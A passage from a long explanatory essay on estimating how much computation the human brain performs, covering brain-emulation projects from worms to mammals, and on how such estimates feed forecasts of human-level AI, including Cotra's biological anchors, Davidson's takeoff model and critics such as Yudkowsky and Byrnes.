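One method was to remove transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain, and see whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected one or two games. Some were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, but these transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs like adding two numbers, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specific to that game.

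Analysing the wiring was similarly misleading. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording found interesting patterns, but none of their methods produced the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, does some arithmetic and stores the result.

Methods that fail on a microprocessor might still work on a brain, but most of the differences Jonas and Kording discuss make the chip easier to study. It is small, its parts are identical and free of noise, and experimenters can measure and change anything. One limitation is that a whole game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept that they might have learned more by removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation, but experiments on animals rarely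 isolate a single operation either.

The simulator also ran the games perfectly, which matters just as much for estimates of computing power. A complete wiring diagram and knowledge of how each transistor responds were enough to copy the chip without any idea of what its parts were for. The copy was very inefficient. Carlsmith cites a transistor-level simulation of the 6502 that ran at about 1 kilohertz on a 1-gigahertz computer, or about a million computer cycles for each cycle of the chip. As with the V100, a program could skip most of that work if its author knew what the circuit was for.

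Evidence from damaged human brains is hard to interpret for the same reasons. A few people are born without a cerebellum, which normally contains 80% of the brain's neurons, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, if at all. In a study of patients who had one hemisphere removed or disconnected to stop severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53. But intelligence tests cover only some of what the brain can do, so the missing tissue should still count toward the estimate of computing power. People without a cerebellum often have trouble controlling movement, and Carlsmith doubts that a brain without one could manage neurosurgery or calligraphy.

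Brain mapping has advanced a great deal since the microprocessor test, but Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the problem that test exposed, inferring function directly from structure, as unsolved.

### The worm

The 1986 map of *C. elegans* shows roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions among the worm's 300 or so neurons. For the worm, unlike the chip, researchers lack the crucial knowledge of how each part responds to its inputs. The map also doesn't show how strong the connections are, and its makers had to combine tissue from several animals. Later maps suggest that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

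Recording the neurons' activity is also difficult because the worm bends and deforms as it moves. No large dataset covers 90% of its neurons at once. For one of the better datasets, Atanas and colleagues (2023) recorded about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm.

OpenWorm, which began in 2011, has produced a detailed model that can crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, so the model can't react to what its body senses. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), sends signals both ways. It simulates 136 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The model worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag, and removing its synapses or gap junctions impairs its forward movement.

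This is clear progress since Carlsmith's report, but BAAIWorm reproduces only one behaviour, with fewer than half of the worm's neurons. A real worm also follows temperature gradients, searches for food, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. The builders could check their cell models against electrical recordings from only five neurons, and they inferred the settings for the others from neurons with similar functions.

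Simeon and colleagues (2024) tried to do without the missing biological details by training neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If more data kept reducing the error at the same rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would predict only neural activity, since they have no senses or body.

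Modellers still lack the rule that each neuron follows, rather than the computing power to simulate a worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, ordinary consumer hardware easily meets the needs of such a simulation. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed to find the rules by stimulating neurons systematically until they had measured how every one responds to its inputs.

### The fruit fly

Shiu and colleagues (2024) used a complete wiring map of the adult fruit fly brain to build a model with more than 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which Philip Shiu co-wrote, describes this work in detail.

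The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which several of the experts in Carlsmith's report consider too simple. The map gives the strength of each connection, and the neurotransmitter that the sending neuron probably uses determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, a scale for the strength of all synapses. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second would make a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

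They then activated different sensory neurons in the model and predicted which others would respond and which were necessary for feeding or grooming. To test the predictions, they recorded neurons in real flies, silenced some and activated others with light. The model's predictions matched the experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons. In a companion study, researchers also used the model to help find the circuits that make a walking fly stop.

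Such crude neurons did impressively well, which supports the lower estimates of how much detail a model needs. But the feeding and grooming circuits are well studied, and the feeding circuit was also used to calibrate the model. The model's neurons are silent unless something activates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also lacks gap junctions and treats neuromodulators such as dopamine as ordinary excitatory signals. As of the 2025 report, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its natural resting level.

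Modeling the fly's neurons at 5 FLOP per neuron per millisecond takes only about 6e8 FLOP/s. Synaptic events would add another 2e8 FLOP/s even if the neurons averaged four spikes a second, which is roughly the most the fly's energy supply would allow. Scaling the neuron figure up to a human brain gives 5e14 FLOP/s, but this is not a new estimate, because the mechanistic method would also multiply 5 FLOP per millisecond by 1e11 neurons. The fly model does provide some evidence that neurons this simple can be good enough when the wiring is right.

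The model also has no body. Its output is a pattern of spikes, and the researchers infer what the fly would do from which motor neurons are active. Other groups have simulated the body instead. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) simulated a fly with 67 body segments and trained an artificial neural network that makes it walk and fly along paths taken from real flies, including sharp turns. In a similar project, NeuroMechFly, the simulated fly can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. The 2024 version includes a model of the fly's visual system, based partly on real wiring, which the simulated fly uses to follow another fly.

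One group has simulated a fly's whole brain without a moving body, and others have simulated a moving body controlled by something less than a whole brain. The moving body is in some ways more relevant to Carlsmith's question, because it performs tasks and he doesn't require it to work the way a fly does. But it performs only a few tasks, so we can't use the network that controls it to estimate how much computation the rest of a fly's behaviour would take.

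### Mouse, rat and human simulations

Modellers have to invent much of the wiring in models of mammalian brains. The Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders placed synapses where the branches of neighbouring neurons came close together, then removed enough of them to match the densities anatomists had measured. The model's spontaneous activity and its responses to simulated whisker movements resembled those of real rats.

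Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the Allen Institute, built a model of part of the mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted its connections until the firing matched recordings from mice, and compared its responses to moving stripes with those of the mice. As with the crab's stomach circuit, very different settings can produce similar activity, so this match is weak evidence that the model is right. Researchers later found that the model did not match another kind of electrical measurement, and they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from elsewhere in the brain.

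At this scale, hardware requirements begin to matter, mostly for memory and communication between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron with up to five compartments takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would need around 1e14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. A single modern AI chip can do the arithmetic but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory.

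If human neurons had the same requirements, 1e11 of them would need between 3e16 and 4e17 FLOP/s and about two petabytes of memory. The upper figure is about what the Fugaku supercomputer can perform. It is also above Carlsmith's range, even though it leaves out most of the chemistry discussed above.

Several groups have run networks close to the size of the human brain, including the Digital Twin Brain, which has 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues class simulations on this scale as feasibility tests with simplified biology. They could hardly be more realistic at present, because the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

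## From the cost of running a brain to a forecast of human-level AI

The earliest forecasters used the falling price of computing to turn an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s into a date. They plotted how many operations per second a fixed sum of money had bought in each past year and extended the line into the future. They expected human-level machines around the year when the line reached their estimate for the brain.

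### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec did this several times over about 25 years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his forecast changed:

| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | The machine he had in mind | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1e12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
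| End of the 1970s | 1e12 | A supercomputer, built with as much effort as goes into weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 1e13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | 1e14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The 1974 estimate came from comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. The two later estimates scale up his estimate for the retina, first by neuron count and then by volume.

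Moravec pushed his forecast date for human-level AI later by more than 40 years, although his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose only a hundredfold. Most of the delay came from the computer's assumed price, which he cut from a few billion dollars to $1,000 as he gave up hope that anyone would pay for a giant project. In 1998, he argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and he took $1,000 as a reasonable price for the "brain".

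Moravec's 1998 paper has enough numbers to roughly reconstruct his forecast. At the time, a supercomputer that cost about $20 million could do a few million MIPS, or around 150 MIPS for every $1,000. Computing power per dollar had to double about 19 times to reach 100 million MIPS for $1,000. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At these rates, computers would reach that level in 2036, 2026 and 2017 respectively, and Moravec predicted the 2020s.

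These forecasters did not worry much about errors in the brain estimate because, by the same arithmetic, a 100-fold error is between six and seven doublings and moves the date by only 7 to 13 years.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. It gives different dates for Moravec, 2010 in his 1988 forecast and 2040 in his 1999 forecast. The two accounts may refer to different milestones, since a supercomputer reaches any given speed long before a personal computer does.

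### Replies to the objection about software

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that the field still needed several major theoretical breakthroughs.

Moravec replied with the history of AI programs, which he thought had improved about as fast as researchers got better hardware. Vision programs could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text worked well with about 10 MIPS using hand-coded rules, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Carlsmith quotes him telling the economist Robin Hanson that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software, which he expected to get by reverse-engineering the brain.

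Moravec's examples show that slow hardware can delay progress in software, but not that the software will arrive soon after the hardware does. By 2020, many AI laboratories could afford ten V100 chips, which together supply 1e15 FLOP/s, ten times his estimate for the brain, but none had a human-level program to run on them.

### Why training became the question

Machine learning let forecasters account for some of the missing software, because engineers now produce it by training. Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998. He imagined large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would learn from examples and copy the result into every robot sold. But he still based his forecast date on the price of the robot's own computer.

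A forecast based on training asks when someone will be able to afford the factory's computer. The brain's FLOP/s is still an input, and the simplest way to use it is to treat growing up as a training run. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so with Carlsmith's central estimate:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

This is a small amount of computation by the standards of modern AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* puts the training compute of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, at about 2.5e24 FLOP. If the brain estimate is about right, a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to produce human-level AI with the training methods of 2022.

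One possible reason is that a baby's brain is not a blank network. In the comments on Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader compared a newborn's brain to a network that evolution has already trained, which would mean that the real training run was vastly longer than a lifetime. Another replied that the genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's synapses, so nearly all of what an adult knows must come from experience. Even if the second reader is right, the genome could supply a very good learning method, which engineers would have to find.

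### The biological anchors model

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra tried to account for both possibilities and several in between. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found it the most informative forecast on the subject, with some caveats.

Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a "transformative model" with the algorithms of 2020, then when a project might be able to afford that much computation. A transformative model is a single model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run.

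For the training compute, she used six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity. Epoch AI calls these anchors.

The **lifetime** estimate is the calculation above with a large upward adjustment. Cotra's median is about 1e28 FLOP, or 10,000 times the simple product. She went higher because things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and because if so little computation were enough, a project the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game *StarCraft II*, would have had a good chance of producing transformative AI already, and investors would presumably have noticed. Epoch AI says that plugging in the brain estimates gives about 1e27 FLOP, but that would require a brain of 1e18 FLOP/s, so the 1e27 figure probably already includes some of the adjustment.

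The **evolution** estimate treats everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons as the training run. Cotra assumed that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much on average as a nematode, a tiny worm. The median estimate is about 1e41 FLOP. If neurons have existed for between half a billion and a billion years, this works out to a few thousand FLOP/s per animal.

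**Neural network.** Three of the six hypotheses belong to this group, and they carry most of the weight in the model. They assume that a transformative model will be about as expensive to run as a brain, and then estimate what it would take to train a network of that size with ordinary machine learning. The steps are:

1. Set the model's running cost, F, at roughly the brain's. The unit is FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that uses 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but reads 1,000 times as fast has the same F.
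2. Work out the number of parameters, N, which are the adjustable weights in the network. Cotra assumed the same ratio of parameters to running cost as in the neural networks of her time, so N is proportional to F.
3. Estimate the number of data points, D. From published experiments on how networks improve with size, she took D to grow in proportion to N^0.8.
4. Choose an effective horizon length, H. This is how much data, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word it is about one second. For a task such as running a research project, the result might not be clear for months.

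The training compute is then:

C = F × H × D

Nobody knows the right horizon, so Cotra divided the possibilities into short, medium and long. Even the short-horizon estimate, centred on about 1e32 FLOP, implies training for far longer than a human childhood. A model that uses 1e15 FLOP per subjective second would have to train for 1e17 subjective seconds, or about three billion years, to use that much.

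The **genome hypothesis** also assumes a model that needs as much computing power to run as a brain, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, somewhat under a billion. It treats training as a search that resembles evolution but is far more efficient because it uses gradients. Feedback in evolution comes from whole lives, so each data point is several years long.

The last column of this table is an illustration worked out from the formulas, not a result that Cotra published.

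| Anchor | Length of one data point | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Effect of a brain estimate 100 times higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Not used | 1e28 | 5% | 100 times more |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e32 | 15% | 4,000 times more |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% | 4,000 times more |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | 20% | 4,000 times more |
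| Genome | Several years | 1e33 | 10% | 100 times more |
| Evolution | Not used | 1e41 | 10% | None, or 100 times more |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

### When someone could afford it

Cotra projected three trends from 2025 to 2100. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for the same result every two to three years, until they reached a limit that differs between the anchors. The largest budget for a training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

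With its two halves combined, the model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for early dates, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation. She thought they were probably too low for late dates, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to reach transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

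### How much the brain estimate matters to the date

If the brain needs 100 times as many FLOP/s as Carlsmith's central estimate, the lifetime and genome anchors rise by the same factor of 100. The neural-network anchors rise much more, because a larger network also needs more data:

100 × 100^0.8 ≈ 4,000

The effect on the evolution anchor depends on why the estimate was wrong. If every neuron takes more arithmetic than Carlsmith thought, the worms' neurons do too, and the anchor also rises a hundredfold. If the estimate was wrong only about something specific to human brains, the anchor does not change.

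With Cotra's trends, affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, doubles about 1.3 times a year while all three continue. That falls to about 0.8 once the budget reaches its ceiling. This makes it possible to convert errors in the inputs into years:

| Change | Training compute | Delay while budgets grow | Delay after the budget ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain estimate 100 times higher, lifetime or genome anchor | 100 times more | 5 years | 8 years |
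| Brain estimate 100 times higher, neural-network anchors | 4,000 times more | 9 years | 15 years |
| Horizon of 1e9 seconds instead of 1 second | 1e9 times more | 23 years | 37 years |

A brain estimate 100 times lower brings the date forward by about the same amounts. The delays are approximate. The model also limits how far hardware and algorithms can improve, so a large enough increase in the brain estimate can make an anchor unreachable instead of delaying it.

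Moving from the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range (1e13 FLOP/s) to the top (1e17 FLOP/s) would shift the neural-network anchors by roughly 18 to 30 years, which is a lot for someone deciding what to work on this decade. Uncertainty about the horizon is larger still, and Cotra considered it the largest in the model. Most of it would remain even if neuroscientists settled the brain estimate.

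### Why Cotra brought her dates forward

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 35% chance that it would arrive by 2036, up from 15% in 2020.

The main one was that she now required less of the model. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it could help build the more general systems. If people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI systems that made them work ten times as fast would cut that to about one year. A model that automates one field can presumably be smaller than one that automates all of them.

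A transformative model can probably also train on shorter tasks than Cotra had expected. She had thought that such a model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would require long horizons. She still saw little evidence that this could be done with little computing power, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need the ability. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second, would be enough.

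Other changes concerned the trends. Useful AI products would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, which would speed up progress in both. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Deep learning had kept improving with scale and had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks.

Cotra's median moved by ten years for these reasons, while the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s stayed the same. A hundredfold change in that estimate would have moved the median by about as much.

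One update went the other way. In 2022, a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla found that training uses compute most efficiently when data grows in proportion to N, not N^0.8. Following this rule should produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. But Cotra's method fixes the model's size from the brain and then calculates how much data a model of that size needs. Chinchilla's rule requires more data, so a better way to train models oddly makes the forecast later. The rule also makes the neural-network anchors more sensitive to the brain estimate, so a hundredfold increase in that estimate now multiplies training compute by 10,000.

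Several readers objected that a more efficient way to train AI should hardly make us expect human-level AI later. One pointed out that an animal can't easily double its data, because it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. The brain may therefore be larger than it would need to be if data were plentiful, in which case a smaller network with more data could match it. Another answered that a larger network learns more from the same data, and that fast learning matters most in human-level intelligence. If the first reader is right, Carlsmith's 1e15 could be a sound estimate of what is enough to match the brain but a poor guide to the size of the first human-level models.

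### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement and replaced her simple trends with an economic model. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020.

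The central quantity is effective compute:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess was that training AI for 100% of the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it for 20%. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about threefold a year on average, and a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. In the full model, AI that can do some of the tasks also speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which shortens the time to about five years. When he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median time was three years.

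Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's model. Besides help from AI itself, Davidson allowed for larger training budgets and the possibility of compensating for a weaker model by running it with huge amounts of computation.

Here, a low brain estimate implies both an earlier transition and less time to react to it. A forum summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives Davidson's median requirement as 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and notes that a requirement of about 1e31 would make the transition significantly faster. If human-level AI is easier to train, the 20% and 100% points can't be as far apart. Developers would also reach the first point with only a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of the gap by using more chips.

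### What happened to the trends

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses newer data to look for the model's largest mistake. In 2025, John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with measurements collected by Epoch AI. Their assumptions about spending and the price of computation were fairly close, but they had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured rate was about 3 times. Combined with growth in hardware and in the length of training runs, this made effective compute grow 10.7 times a year. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox entered the new numbers.

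Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but not on a task that no model can do yet. Later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet than at the frontier, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

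Faster growth makes the brain estimate less important, but only while that growth lasts. At 10.7 times a year, it takes two years to make up for a hundredfold increase in the training compute required, and three and a half for a 4,000-fold increase. On Cotra's trends, it takes five and nine years.

Some of the model's successors set the requirement without a brain estimate. In its 2026 update, AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed for an automated programmer from "time horizons", which the research organisation METR measures as the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. The method still extrapolates from computation to ability, but it starts from existing AI systems instead of the brain.

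### A forecast with a much larger brain estimate

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reaches a very different conclusion, partly because it uses a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power. It puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered the paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance at between about 10% and 45%.

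They estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, which is at least 1,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Carlsmith considers 1e15 FLOP/s probably enough and more than 1e21 unlikely to be necessary, so those two figures are not the ends of a single range.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the estimate in the older way, for the cost of running a system instead of training one. Their definition of transformative AI requires it to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour. With Cotra's corrected price for 2020, a dollar bought about 1e18 FLOP, so an hour of computation at different brain estimates would have cost:

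| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Cost of one hour at 2020 prices |
| --- | --- |
| 1e15 | About $4 |
| 1e17 | About $400 |
| 1e20 | About $400,000 |
| 1e21 | About $4 million |

This calculation is illustrative, but it agrees with their judgement that hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware's cost-efficiency to improve by at most two orders of magnitude in 15 years. They also allowed that AI might need far less or far more computation than the brain, and gave a 16% chance that the computation would be cheap enough by 2043. With an estimate of 1e15, it was already cheap enough in 2020.

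Even so, their 0.4% is due mainly to factors other than the brain estimate. They multiply ten probabilities, including 60% for inventing the algorithms, 60% for good cheap robots, and 70% for avoiding delay by regulation. If running costs were certain to be low enough, the product would rise only to 2.5%. If it were also certain that enough chips and power stations could be built, which they put at 46%, the product would be about 5%.

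They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, but reply that every step is necessary and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Whether this is convincing depends mostly on how they define the AI they are forecasting. An AI system that could do any desk job but had no robot body would not meet their definition, although Cotra would probably count it as transformative.

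### Counting digital minds

Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is still used to forecast dates and for other purposes. Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities adopts it in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a report on how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence might exist in the coming decades. Shiller makes one estimate from the demand for such systems and another from the supply of chips. For the supply estimate, Shiller projects the world's AI computing power, assumes a share for digital minds, and converts that share into a number of individuals.

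He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and that computing power is unlikely to limit their number. An error in the brain estimate matters more here than in a forecast of dates, where exponential growth in computing power can reduce the error to a delay of a few years. If each mind needs 100 times as much computation, the same chips support a hundredth as many minds. Because 1e15 is not a minimum, dividing by it could also greatly undercount the minds that efficient programs would allow. Shiller's demand estimate doesn't have this problem, because it counts the roles people would want such systems to fill.

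## Objections to brain-based forecasts and the test of existing AI systems

Brain-based forecasts assume that the brain's computing power is evidence about machines built very differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this assumption in a 2021 essay written as a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

### Brains and computers use resources differently

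According to Yudkowsky, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the available computing power. In 1988, he projected that supercomputers would reach 1e13 operations per second by about 2010, and they did in 2008. But he had no graph of the other two quantities, and not knowing either one is enough to ruin the forecast. A brain estimate shows only how much computation evolution's design needs, so it doesn't supply either of them.

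Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That forecast is obviously absurd because people know roughly how brains and chips use energy. In his view, the equivalent forecast from computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it.

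He also gives a reason to expect a large difference. A typical neuron can't fire more than about 200 times a second, so a quick act of perception can involve no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by performing a vast number of operations at once, while a chip can do billions of steps in sequence every second. A fast sequential machine can do a slow parallel machine's work one part at a time, but many sequential jobs can't be split into parts that run at the same time. So the brain may use enormous numbers of operations on tasks that a chip could do with far fewer.

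None of this conflicts with Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing power is enough, since that amount may be far above the minimum. The objection is to using the estimate to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast from watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and showed insect-like abilities at roughly the power an insect uses, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation comes close to meeting these conditions. This is a fair answer to the charge that the comparison is arbitrary. But "insect-like" is a loose standard, and steady improvement with more computation doesn't show that anything special happens at the brain's level of computation.

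### The brain figure as a loose upper bound

Karnofsky's main reply was that the biological anchors model sets a rough limit on the date rather than pinpointing it. Cotra had argued in 2020 that by the time anyone can afford to train a transformative model by the route she described, somebody will plausibly have built one by that route or a cheaper one. New methods are therefore consistent with the argument, as long as they arrive before the expensive one becomes affordable. Cotra still treated her result as a rough central estimate, because obstacles she had left out, such as data and regulation, could cause delays.

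The bound holds only if the compute-intensive approach would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a model like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. By 2026, this looked too pessimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, the relationship between scale and performance has mostly held and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning.

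*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) disputes this, arguing that test-time compute, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, is just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter replied that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs. Since developers changed the training recipe as they scaled it up, nobody knows how far the 2020 recipe would have gone on its own.

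A bound can also be true but too loose to help. If a student could rerun all the computation of evolution for $1,000, it would be hard to believe that human-level AI was still centuries away. One critic answered that nobody expects evolution's computation to ever cost so little, and that rerunning it could be much harder than building AI. Karnofsky pointed out that the evolution anchor still implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. That estimate is useful in arguing with someone who expects transformative AI in 500 years, but it can't settle whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

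Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050, which matched a half-serious rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that the historical data fit the rule poorly. His own median was about 2060, and some people who used the same report expected transformative AI within 15 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, was one of those with earlier dates. He replaced Cotra's inputs with his own and recalls getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky sees this as evidence against the method, because a model that can give either 2030 or 2050 may only reflect what its user already believed. Kokotajlo says working with the model changed his mind. But *Contra Alexander's half-defence* reports that his main improvement was to discard the biological anchors and use his own estimates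 of the training requirement. He kept the comparison between the effective compute AI needs and the amount developers can afford.

### Whether the brain wastes its capacity

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, argues that a program could do what the brain's learning algorithm does with far less hardware than a count of synapses suggests. He gives the example of a simplified neuron whose synapses form clusters of ten. When all ten synapses in a cluster receive a spike at once, the dendrite spikes too. To reproduce this, a program only needs simple logic to check whether all ten synapses in any cluster have received a spike, and doesn't have to multiply every input by a weight.

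Modeling larger structures as single units could reduce the required computation even more. The cortex contains closely connected groups of about 100 neurons called minicolumns. Byrnes guesses that a future programmer might write one function for whatever a minicolumn does instead of simulating each neuron. He tentatively estimates less than one FLOP per synaptic event, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100 for transmitting the signal.

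Similarly, he thinks counting synapses overstates how much the brain can store by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because a synapse takes part in calculations as well as storing information. If 1,000 calculations use the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses where a computer could store the fact once.

A computer engineer who disagreed calculated that the brain needs 68 terabytes to store its weights and about 7e16 operations per second. He assumed that it has 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that every connection updates every millisecond. His rate exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate mostly because it includes updates to connections that have received no spike. Byrnes also questioned the memory figure, since deep networks that handle language, images and movement need 100 to 100,000 times less memory.

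One reply is that spare capacity may help with learning. Networks with more parameters than they need to store what they have learned may learn from fewer examples. On this view, the brain's extra synapses help it learn quickly, and a compressed copy might retain as much knowledge but learn more slowly.

Byrnes doubts that this explains a thousandfold excess. If a network could shrink by 99.9%, he would expect someone to find a way to train it in compressed form. Mathematicians can already calculate, without storing the networks, how certain infinitely large ones would learn. But that method's training time grows with the square of the number of examples, so with a lot of data it saves memory but requires much more computation.

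Evidence from language models fits both Byrnes's claim that knowledge takes little storage and the claim that a small network needs more data to make up for its size, so it doesn't settle the question. The models hold a wider range of facts than any person, in much less memory than 68 terabytes. But they learn from trillions of words, while someone who read nonstop for 32 years at 3.5 words a second would read only about 3.5 billion.

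### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Yudkowsky supports his view that the brain is wasteful by saying that its computation uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, thinks this is almost certainly wrong. The theoretical minimum for erasing a bit excludes the extra energy needed to make operations reliable and to move signals along wires. Cannell argues that the brain is close to the practical limit once these are included.

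His comparison with AI chips shows how much the choice of units matters. Byrnes had estimated that running 1e15 FLOP/s would take 200 kilowatts, using the efficiency of general-purpose supercomputers. Cannell pointed out that an A100, a chip designed for AI, can perform more than 1e15 simple low-precision operations per second on 250 watts. He puts the brain at about 1e14 synaptic events per second. Per joule of energy, that gives:

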